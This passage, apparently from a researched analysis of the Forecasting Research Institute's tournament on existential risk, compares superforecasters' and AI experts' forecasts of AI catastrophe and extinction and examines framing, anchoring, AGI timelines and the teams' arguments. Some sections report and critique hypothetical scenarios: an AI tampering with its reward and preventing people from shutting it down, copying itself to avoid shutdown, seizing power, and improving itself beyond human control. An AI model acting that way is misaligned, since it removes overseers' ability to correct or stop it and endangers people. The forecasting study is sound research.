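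The ranking of dangers changed much less than the probabilities did. The graduates' median for AI extinction was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause in the first format and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians can differ from the typical respondent's own ratio, but these figures suggest that people's comparisons between risks may be more stable than their absolute estimates.

FRI changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing odds from the effect of the examples. To separate them, readers proposed one version that would give the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another that would keep the "1 in X" format but use more common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the estimates stayed low only with the rare examples, those examples would be responsible.

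An FRI employee, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it had probably affected the tournament participants less, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed but said a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of several hundred thousand, their median for AI extinction would be about 1 in 263,000.

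The superforecasters' other answers give some support to the employee's view. Their median forecast for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and some individual forecasts for 2100 were far lower. The percentage format therefore did not stop them from using very small numbers, though it may have influenced how small those numbers were. FRI did not repeat the odds experiment with superforecasters or experts in the tournament, although the employee said in 2023 that FRI had started a project on forecasting low probabilities.

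### The estimates participants read beforehand

The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A critic noticed that four of the seven were 5%, close to the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction. He suspected that the experts were reluctant to move far from the familiar figure. He thought superforecasters were better at resisting anchors and may have noticed that most of the estimates came from the same community.

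Both groups had access to the same list, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected them differently. The experts' answers also varied so widely that many cannot have stayed close to 5%. Some would have known the published estimates before they joined, so removing the list would have made little difference to their answers.

The method behind an earlier estimate can also influence a forecast. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied the approach of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith had divided the path to disaster into steps and multiplied their probabilities. His first four were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which give about 14% for AI systems seeking power in ways that cause enormous damage. The participant suspected that people who are unsure about a step tend to choose probabilities near 50%. A forecaster who knew nothing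 about any of the four steps and gave each one 50% would get about 6%.

Anchors may also have lowered some forecasts. The participant who put AI extinction at 22% thought others saw Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable estimates and hesitated to go higher. To measure the effect in either direction, FRI would have had to withhold the list from a random half of the participants until they had made their first forecasts.

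## The probability left for worlds without an AI catastrophe

The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which leaves a 97.87% chance of none. The AI experts gave 12%, which leaves 88%. The table divides each group's probability among three outcomes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 97.87% | 88% |
| AI catastrophe short of extinction | about 1.75% | about 9% |
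| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The top row gives the exact median chance of no AI catastrophe, which is 100% minus the median chance of one. This works because subtracting every forecast from 100% reverses their order but keeps the same forecasters in the middle. The middle row is approximate because it subtracts one median from another. Like a ratio of medians, the result may not match any forecaster's own answer.

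The table also treats every AI extinction as an AI catastrophe, although a slow enough extinction might never kill 10% of people within five years. Whether that could happen by 2100 depends on which population the 10% is measured against. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams uses the population at the start of the five-year period. On that measure, if AI killed just under 10% in every such period from 2023 to 2100, and births balanced all other deaths, about 1.6 billion people would still be alive in 2100. To bring the population below 5,000 by then, AI would have to kill faster, and at some point it would cross the 10% threshold.

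The answer would be different if the baseline were fixed at the 2022 population. Eight billion deaths spread evenly over 77 years come to about 520 million every five years, less than a tenth of that population, so an extinction that slow would belong in both the top and bottom rows.

### What the complement contains

The remaining probability covers very different futures. AI research might stall, leaving the computers of 2100 able to do little that those of 2022 could not. AI systems might cure most diseases and make nearly everyone rich. A dictatorship might use AI to watch every citizen so that no revolt can succeed, or AI systems might rule over humans who live on in comfort. None of these futures has to involve the deaths that FRI's questions count.

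The worlds without an AI catastrophe include some very deadly ones. If AI killed people slowly enough, the population could fall from 8 billion to 1.6 billion without meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably no event in recorded history would meet it either. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

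Faster disasters can also kill less than 10% of humanity. FRI's pathogen questions, which used two death tolls, give some idea of how much probability might lie just below that threshold. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and a 1% chance that one would kill more than 10%. For engineered pathogens they gave 4% and 0.8%. Their forecasts were therefore about four or five times higher at the lower threshold. If AI followed the same pattern, they would have given roughly 8% to 11% to an AI disaster that killed more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. There is no strong reason to expect the same pattern, but the comparison suggests that the remaining 97.87% could include a substantial chance of a smaller AI disaster.

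A world that survives until 2100 could still be heading for extinction. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human work, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which places about two-thirds of the risk in the twenty-second century. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, so they expected most of the risk to come within a few decades of AGI.

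For these reasons, the complement is not the probability of a good future, or even an ordinary one. Estimating that probability would require separate forecasts of dictatorship, loss of control and other harms that leave people alive. Hadshar lists one broader estimate, from the grant-maker Future Fund, which implies a 5.8% chance that by 2070 humanity loses control of AGI and either goes extinct or has its potential drastically curtailed. That is higher than the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100, but different people produced the two numbers, so the difference does not measure the probability of the futures FRI left out. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with a smaller group, whose members also forecast wider harms over the next thousand years.

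### Catastrophes from other causes

The worlds without an AI catastrophe also include those in which a nuclear war kills a billion people, provided that AI did not cause it. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause, as Hadshar reports them. The pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament and cover only 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
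|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 1% |

In the superforecasters' forecasts, AI accounts for about 1% of the total catastrophe risk until 2030, and nuclear weapons account for 59%. By 2100, AI's share rises to 24% and the nuclear share falls to 44%. The superforecasters thus saw AI as a minor danger for the rest of the 2020s that would become a major one later, while the nuclear danger was already present.

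Even with no risk of an AI catastrophe, these forecasts would leave a chance of about 7% that something else kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than three times the AI risk. At 800 million deaths per catastrophe, the expected toll is at least 55 million people, compared with 17 million for AI. A government that accepted the superforecasters' numbers and wanted to prevent mass death would have good reason to work on arms control and pandemic preparedness, whatever it did about AI. AI is the larger risk for extinction. Nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters together come to about 0.09%, less than a quarter of the figure for AI.

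The median forecasts for separate causes add up to 7.98% for catastrophe, less than the 9.05% forecast for any cause, and to 0.47% for extinction, less than the 1% forecast for any cause. FRI asked about the total separately, so participants may have been allowing for dangers that nobody had listed. But medians can also produce such a gap without any unlisted dangers. If three people each see a 1% risk of extinction, one only from AI, one only from nuclear war and one only from a pathogen, the median total is 1% but the median for each cause is zero.

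The causes also overlap. Williams suggests that some biology experts may have counted pathogens released by an AI system in their forecasts of the overall danger from pathogens. Safeguards against one danger may therefore reduce the other. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a later FRI study of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), experts thought certain AI capabilities could raise biological risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. They expected the risk to fall almost to its original level if AI developers added safeguards and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening those orders would hinder both human attackers and AI systems, so a funder can support it without deciding which is more dangerous.

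Experts were more pessimistic about the total. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The 8-point difference between that 20% and the AI experts' 12% is not an estimate of the risk from everything else, because the 12% comes from 30 AI specialists, while the 20% comes from experts across all the tournament's fields, most of whom did not specialise in AI.

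The subtraction can produce a figure that no expert forecast. Suppose two AI experts give AI 12% and everything else 5%, for a total of 17%, while three experts on nuclear war and climate give AI 3% and everything else 17%, for a total of 20%. The median total is 20%, and subtracting the AI experts' 12% leaves 8% for everything else, although each of the five put it at either 5% or 17%. Finding out what experts thought about non-AI risk would require subtracting each person's AI forecast from that person's total.

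The biology specialists' answers suggest that experts' higher total came partly from risks other than AI. Their median forecasts for engineered pathogens were a 3% chance of catastrophe, about four times the superforecasters' figure, and a 1% chance of extinction, about a hundred times theirs. But only seven of the specialists completed the later survey, so replacing a couple of them could have changed those medians considerably.

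### What the extinction forecasts imply about AGI

Many of the futures without an AI catastrophe contain no advanced AI. How likely participants thought AGI was can be estimated indirectly from the survey after the tournament, in which they forecast extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives. Hadshar compares these forecasts with the same respondents' tournament forecasts.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
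|---|---|---|
| Without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

A person's overall probability of AI extinction is an average over worlds with and without AGI by 2070:

P(extinction) = P(extinction | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(extinction | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

The second product cannot be negative, so the first cannot exceed the total. Dividing by P(extinction | AGI) gives an upper limit:

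P(AGI) ≤ P(extinction) / P(extinction | AGI)

The limit is 0.225/1, or 22.5%, for the superforecasters and 2/6, or 33%, for the AI experts. Someone whose own answers matched the superforecasters' medians could not consistently give AGI by 2070 a probability above 22.5%.

The true figure should be lower, since AI could still cause extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived in, say, 2080. FRI also asked about AGI directly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports median forecasts for AGI by 2070 of 13% from the superforecasters and 20% from the AI experts, which fall inside both limits. Under the first equation, the superforecasters would then need to give AI extinction a probability of about 0.11% in worlds where AGI has not arrived by 2070, and the AI experts 1%. Both figures are plausible, so the survey's answers about AGI are reasonably consistent.

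The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" given AGI without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the tournament, so their answers, read literally, would mean that AGI by 2070 adds nothing to the total risk. They are unlikely to have meant this, since they considered AI the most likely cause. Many of them probably took the question to be about extinction caused by AI, and Hadshar presents the answers that way. If their answers also included 0.09 percentage points for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters, the limit would rise only to about 25%.

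### The tournament's own AGI dates

The limits fit much less well with what participants had said about AGI during the tournament itself. One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 46% and 87%. (Participants also forecast it for 2030, a date that has yet to arrive.)

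The AI experts' 46% for 2050 is above their 33% limit for 2070. The superforecasters' 20.5% for 2050 is just below their own 2070 limit, but to stay within it, their probability would have to rise by only two points between 2050 and 2070 and then by 52 points between 2070 and 2100. A straight line between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% by 2070.

Tournament participants also forecast when a single AI system would meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine and learning a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The table compares these ways of estimating the chance of advanced AI by 2070.

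| Estimate of advanced AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, asked directly | 3.8% | 15% |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 20% |
| Upper limit from the extinction forecasts | 22.5% | 33% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, on a straight line from 2050 to 2100 | 42% | 62% |
| A system that passes the four tests | over 50% | over 50% |

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some inputs to a model from Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, with tournament forecasts. The model uses trends in computing to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. "Transformative AI" here means that world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about fourteen times the probability they gave when asked directly. But the forecasters supplied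 only some of the inputs and never endorsed the model, so its output is weak evidence of what they believed.

Much of the spread in the table comes from different definitions of AGI. In the survey, AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists while it is still too expensive to replace most workers, and a system could pass all four tests but be unable to run a farm or a hospital. A forecaster could therefore consistently give a 13% probability to AGI as the survey defined it and 42% to Bostrom affirming that AGI exists.

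The respondents were also different. All 78 superforecasters in the survey answered its AGI question, whereas at most 32 had forecast Bostrom's announcement. Only five AI experts had forecast it, compared with 23 in the survey. Dropouts do not explain the difference in forecasts, because the superforecasters who forecast the announcement and later completed the survey had a median of 21% for 2050, almost the same as the full group. Nor does ChatGPT's release. FRI ran the survey from November 2022 to February 2023, and a surprisingly capable chatbot should have made AGI seem closer, but the survey's numbers were lower.

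The limits could fail even if the questions used the same definitions and the same people answered them, because the limits apply to one person's beliefs and a group's medians can break them. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of AGI at 90%, 90% and 10%, and the probability of extinction given AGI at 0.1%, 1% and 2%. If they see no risk of extinction without AGI, their overall extinction forecasts are 0.09%, 0.9% and 0.2%. The median extinction forecasts are then 0.2% overall and 1% given AGI, which would imply that the probability of AGI is at most 20%. But the median forecast for AGI is 90%, even though each forecaster's beliefs are consistent.

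Some of the inconsistency was real, though. The survey also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a year by 2100. This is the definition of transformative AI without the mention of AI, and with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070. The superforecasters' median was 3.8% for 2070 but 3% for 2100, and the AI experts' fell from 15% to 5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them gave the later deadline a lower probability, which is a contradiction because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label "transformative AI" may have made such growth easier to imagine.

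The answers also changed when FRI asked participants how strongly they agreed with a statement instead of asking for a probability. About 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within fifty years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts from all fields, the shares were 36% and 61%.

These contradictions have a modest effect on the extinction forecasts. If the superforecasters had kept to the 42% implied by the Bostrom question and to their 1% chance of extinction given AGI, their overall forecast would have been at least 0.42%, compared with the 0.225% they gave. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 3.7% instead of 2%. Both figures are less than double the originals, and the AI experts' figure is still about nine times the superforecasters'.

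How the remaining probability divides between worlds with and without AGI depends heavily on which AGI forecast is used. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would announce the arrival of AGI by 2100. If that is also the chance of AGI itself, and an AI catastrophe has a 2.13% chance, then at least 72% of the total probability goes to worlds with AGI and no AI catastrophe. On this reading, most of the superforecasters' optimism was about what AGI would do once it existed. The survey's 13% forecast for AGI by 2070 suggests instead that many of them expected little danger because they thought AI capable of replacing human workers was a long way off.

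Forecasters have come to expect AGI sooner since the tournament. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five types of forecaster it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from a different FRI panel in June 2026, gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI if it arrives this century. Earlier dates alone would close little of the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction. When forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 but kept the group's 2022 view of its dangers would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, a third of the AI experts' original forecast.

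## The arguments behind the low and high forecasts

Hadshar quotes passages from nine of the teams' written rationales, with separate passages for AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The passages show which arguments people made, but not how many people found each one convincing. They are especially useful for understanding the low forecasts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that critics of the idea that AI poses an existential risk have sometimes had extensive media coverage, but that hardly any scholarly work develops their position systematically.

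Forecasters who argued for low probabilities said that enthusiasts had wrongly promised human-level AI before, and that the methods of 2022 might never produce it. If it did arrive, they expected governments to regulate it and armies to keep it away from their most dangerous weapons. An AI system that attacked people anyway would, they said, have to defeat several nuclear-armed states. To kill nearly everyone, it would also have to hunt down people in deserts and jungles who posed no threat to it.

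People with high forecasts pointed to how quickly AI was improving. They expected companies and armies to give AI systems more and more control because it would be efficient. A system with a badly chosen goal could then treat humans as obstacles or use up things they need to live. If it could also improve itself, it might become far more capable before anyone reacted, and invent new kinds of weapons.

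### Whether advanced AI would arrive in time

Several teams reported that many experts doubted the main approach of 2022, training ever larger neural networks on more data. One team expected AGI to require at least one scientific breakthrough, and probably a few, whose timing would be extremely hard to predict.

Members with higher forecasts replied with examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. One forecaster listed PaLM (writing text), Minerva (solving mathematics problems), AlphaCode (writing programs) and Imagen (drawing pictures), and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. Others replied that skill in particular domains is not general intelligence. By 2026 AI systems could do far more than any of these, so the methods of 2022 did not stall as soon as some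 forecasters expected. People still dispute whether those methods lead to AGI.

The other main reason for doubt was the record of past predictions. Teams mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims and AI experts' general habit of extreme optimism. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, understood why this record was persuasive. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said that someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of hype, with the goal always about 30 years away. He admitted that industries rarely switch from overstating their progress to understating it, but believed the AI industry had.

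The record of hype and missed dates does more to explain the superforecasters' low forecasts for 2030 than their 0.38% forecast for extinction by 2100. Most of the failed predictions were about timing, so they are a good reason to distrust someone who promises AGI within ten years but a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then. FRI also concluded that their doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which progress slows.

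One team expected governments, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners to attack AI systems by corrupting their training data or sabotaging their data centres, which might slow the development of AGI or even reverse it for a time. But such attacks could also raise the risk, since corrupted training data might make a system more dangerous.

### Whether an AI system would have a reason to harm people

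Some forecasters saw no reason for AI systems to want to hurt anyone. One thought a system that took an interest in human affairs would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people could be useful to it. That forecaster's team also asked why such a system would compete for resources on Earth when space has far more.

The reply was that harm does not require ill will. One forecaster imagined an AI system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without considering what breathes it. An AI expert on another team gave a more detailed argument:

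1. Developers train a system to maximise a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.
2. The system finds it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it.
3. People who notice would want to reprogram the system or switch it off.
4. The system foresees this and protects its reward by preventing them from interfering.

In its rationale, the team adds that an ever larger reward would require ever more computing power, until the system had turned all available matter into computers.

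On this argument, a system could come into conflict with people even if nobody designed it to be hostile, but the argument depends on some doubtful assumptions. A system trained with rewards might learn to care about its tasks instead of the reward itself, and would then have no reason to tamper. Even if it did tamper, it might be able to prevent a shutdown just by copying itself to other computers, which would kill nobody. The final step, in which the system consumes everything, assumes that its reward can grow without limit.

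The point about space also has a weakness, because a system would have to build its first rockets and factories from materials on Earth and could compete with humans for a long time before leaving. A future in which AI systems ruled over people without killing them would not be reassuring either.

### Whether people would stay in control

Forecasters who gave low estimates expected people to recognise the danger and limit what AI systems could do. One said a human would always remain "in the loop", able to stop a system that misbehaved. Another suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering those researchers towards safer work. Others expected breakthroughs in safety research because so many people had become interested in it, and some thought AI systems could keep one another in check.

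People with high forecasts thought competition would undermine these safeguards. They argued that companies want profits soon and that a danger that sounds strange is easy to dismiss. One forecaster added that people have limited attention for a collective risk when they also worry about cancer and car accidents. As evidence that safety research was falling behind, one team cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters there had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks in 2022 but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team acknowledged that this was an isolated example.

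One forecaster saw no reason to give AI systems control of nuclear weapons, because delays in nuclear warfare make faster decisions useless and a system might misread its sensors. Another team disagreed, observing that armies were already looking for ways to respond more quickly to a suspected attack. It feared they would turn to AI, wrongly believing that this would make an accidental launch less likely. Even if humans kept the launch decision, a system that only analysed radar data could start a war by convincing a president that missiles were on the way.

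Regulation would be most effective if the danger became obvious before it became severe. One team expected controls to develop if and when AI became a risk, which assumes that AI would not improve too suddenly for people to respond. Improvement could be sudden because an AI system capable of AI research could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. The system might find more efficient algorithms for the computers it already had, or spread to cloud computers elsewhere, so it would not have to wait for new chips.

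The forecasters were much less clear about when this might begin. One guessed that it would take 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power (100,000 to a quadrillion times as much), or the equivalent in better algorithms. If the computing power used for AI grew tenfold every two years, that would take 10 to 30 years.

### Whether an AI system could kill on such a scale

Teams named nuclear war, engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanobots and attacks on supply chains as possible causes of an AI catastrophe. One team thought that control of the world's logistics might be enough, given how much disruption COVID had caused. Some of these routes do not require AGI, since a simpler system used in a military or a power grid could help cause a disaster through an ordinary malfunction.

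On biological weapons, one team replied that intelligence is not the same as knowledge, and that creating a new pathogen would take many laboratory experiments, however clever its designer was. Someone would then have to manufacture and spread it, probably without help from the intended victims. The team raised similar doubts about nanomachines and artificial proteins. These difficulties also limit what sudden improvement could achieve, since even a system that thinks a thousand times faster has to wait for cell cultures to grow.

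Other forecasters expected AI to help the defenders too. It might speed up vaccine development, though producing the vaccines would take time, and new anti-drone weapons might stop swarms of armed drones. Another team argued that a hostile system would be vulnerable while it tried to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all have serious military forces, and any of them might attack it. Until it controlled those industries, the system would also depend on people to keep its computers running.

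People who defended the high forecasts answered that AGI could invent technologies nobody has yet imagined. This is hard to refute but also hard to turn into a probability. It has some historical support. The tournament asked about a period of 78 years, and most people asked in 1922 how a tenth of humanity might die by 2000 would not have mentioned nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons have not killed a tenth of humanity, so the argument for a high forecast requires more than an unforeseen means of destruction.

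### Why extinction is so much harder

To reduce the world's population below 5,000, an AI system would have to leave at most one survivor for every 1.6 million people alive in 2022. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. Even if everyone else were dead, the system would have to kill 99.75% of the people in the Sahara. Another team thought humanity could survive the worst bioweapon if one uncontacted tribe stayed isolated. But under FRI's definition of extinction, that tribe would need at least 5,000 members.

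The forecasters also doubted that an AI system would have a reason to go to this trouble. One team compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AGI would not bother to exterminate because they pose so little threat to it. But humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing their habitats, without wanting to kill them all, so a comparison with animals can also support the opposite conclusion. Another forecaster suggested that AI systems might cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures, and that the cold could kill people in remote places without the AI systems having to find them.

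How well remote communities protect humanity from extinction depends on whether the same event could kill them all. Suppose 100 isolated communities of at least 5,000 people each have a 10% chance of surviving whatever kills everyone else. If their fates are independent, the chance that every community dies is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If their fates are fully linked because they all depend on the same breathable air, the chance is 90%. Remote communities are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a nuclear war or an ordinary pandemic would cause extinction, but a much weaker reason when the threat is a change to the whole planet or a system that deliberately searches for survivors. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the main disagreements was over whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

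None of this makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The two million people in the Sahara are 0.025% of humanity, and a disaster confined to China, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, could pass the 10% threshold. An AI system would not have to reach anyone remote to kill that many people, though one team applied the logistical objection to catastrophe as well. The table shows how some other arguments affect the two forecasts.

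| Argument | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AGI may need new breakthroughs | Somewhat less likely, though simpler AI could still help cause a war | Much less likely |
| Armies may use AI in nuclear planning | More likely | Slightly more likely, since many people would survive |
| AI systems may prefer to control people | Less likely | Less likely |
| States could fight a hostile AI system | Unclear, since the war itself could kill a tenth of humanity | Less likely |
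| AI systems could make Earth uninhabitable | More likely, if it happens quickly | More likely |

Since the AI experts' median forecast for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', the survival of remote communities cannot explain most of the disagreement.

### What to compare AI with

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers when the tournament's questions had a clear history. For example, Astral Codex Ten estimates that past plagues imply roughly a 20% chance of another very deadly natural pandemic by 2100. The experts forecast 8% and the superforecasters 4%, plausibly lower because medicine has improved. The two groups disagreed more about events with no precedent, including AI disasters.

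For AI, the base rate depends on which cases count as similar. Some skeptics compared AI with other new technologies, such as the internet, which had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. On this view, people who expect the largest effects from a new technology are usually wrong. People worried about AI reply that earlier technologies did not pursue goals or make plans. They often prefer to compare AI with the arrival of humans, which harmed many other species.

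Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, shows how much the choice of comparison cases matters. If an event has not occurred in n similar cases, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next one. Comparing AI with 45 earlier technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity, gives 1/47, or 2.13%, which matches the superforecasters' median. Someone who thinks only six technologies were important enough to compare gets 1/8, or 12.5%, close to the AI experts' 12%. There is no evidence that either group calculated its forecast this way, but both forecasts are compatible with a record of no catastrophes.

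The record provides even less evidence about the risk of extinction. However high that risk was, anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, because extinction would have left nobody to look. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would have left many survivors to record it.

Readers of Hadshar's post argued over which group was better placed to choose the comparison. One argued that expertise matters more for forecasting AI than for forecasting geopolitics, because geopolitics is more familiar to most people and has more precedents. Another replied that extinction by a hostile AI system would involve some kind of war, and that AI experts know about software rather than how states respond to threats. Both points seem right, in that the AI experts had the advantage in forecasting what AI systems might become able to do and the superforecasters had it in forecasting how governments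 might react.

Knowledge of AI safety research may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the field's main concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may convince people who learn them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety.

### How much a chain of steps can support

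Another way to estimate an unprecedented risk is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Astral Codex Ten uses three steps: human-level AI (AGI) arrives by 2100, it tries to kill everyone, and it succeeds. The blog guesses that the superforecasters saw about an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if AGI arrives, about a 50% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Together these give a 40% chance of superintelligence. Their median of 0.38% for extinction would then imply about a 1% chance that superintelligence kills nearly everyone, which could come from a 10% chance that it tries and a 10% chance that it succeeds if it tries.

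The first four steps of Carlsmith's chain are that AI systems capable of strategic planning become possible and affordable, that there are strong incentives to build and use them, that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion. Their combined probability is about 14%. Raising the probability of each step by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten points gives 6%. Few people can say whether the chance of strong incentives is 70% or 90%, but differences of that size in all four steps change the result by a factor of four.

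Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps can also give a number that is too low. Whether an AI system tries to seize power and whether people fail to stop it both depend on how capable it is. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being very capable, and each step is 90% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. Each step is then 50% likely overall. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the chance that both happen is 41%. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

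A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. One team worried that one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 50 developers each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5%. However, other developers might contain the damage, and the developers' mistakes would not be independent if they all used the same methods.

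Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments under six headings: whether advanced AI arrives, has the means to kill, has a reason to, improves suddenly, has goals its developers did not intend, and gains control of important systems. An AI catastrophe would not require all six, since it could happen without sudden improvement. But if a forecaster did require all six and gave each a 40% chance given the ones before it, the result would be 0.41%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction. At 56% each, it would be 3.1%, close to the AI experts' median. Modest differences on six questions that nobody in 2022 could answer with much precision can therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about extinction.

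## Why few forecasts moved during the persuasion phase

Few participants changed their minds during nearly three months of discussion, the Forecasting Research Institute reported, even among the most active and despite the bonuses for persuading others. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, described "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament's topics. The discussion should have closed much of the gap between the groups if that gap had come from a handful of arguments that one side had never heard.

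### How the forecasts moved

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed after the tournament that superforecasters had become more sceptical about AI risk during the persuasion phase, which took them further from the AI experts' view. The gap between the two groups still narrowed somewhat, so the AI experts must have lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters did. The general existential-risk experts followed no clear pattern.

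A gap can narrow like this without either side persuading the other. Suppose the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 had started at 0.51% and the experts' at 4%, both invented figures, and that both groups had then cut their forecasts by a quarter. The medians would have ended at 0.38% and 3%, the actual final figures. The difference would have shrunk from 3.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median would still have been about eight times the superforecasters'.

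The median can also stay the same when individuals change their minds. A superforecaster could have raised their estimate thirtyfold, from 0.01% to 0.3%, without changing the median of 0.38%. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by offering new considerations and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions, but he accepted that this had made little difference overall.

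The result for the most active participants suggests that more discussion would not have helped much. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because people chose how active to be, and those who wrote the most comments may have had the firmest opinions.

### What equal weight would have produced

One benchmark for persuasion is the forecast that the groups would have shared if each had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own. For small probabilities, it makes sense to average the logarithms of the odds, which places the compromise the same factor above one side's odds as below the other's. The superforecasters' odds of AI extinction by 2100 are 0.0038/0.9962, or about 0.00381, and the AI experts' are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.0309. Averaging their logarithms amounts to taking the square root of their product:

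√(0.00381 × 0.0309) ≈ 0.0109

Odds of 0.0109 correspond to a probability of about 1.1%. The same steps give 5.2% for an AI catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Average of log-odds | Average of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two groups could have met at 1.1% only if the superforecasters had almost tripled their extinction forecast and the AI experts had cut theirs by nearly two-thirds.

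Each group could justify giving its own view more weight, the superforecasters because of their record and the AI experts because of their knowledge of the subject. But if each had given its own view three times the weight of the other's, the superforecasters would have moved to 0.64% and the experts to 1.8%, reducing the ratio between their forecasts from 7.9 to 2.8. To stay as far apart as they did, both groups must have given the other's opinion very little weight.

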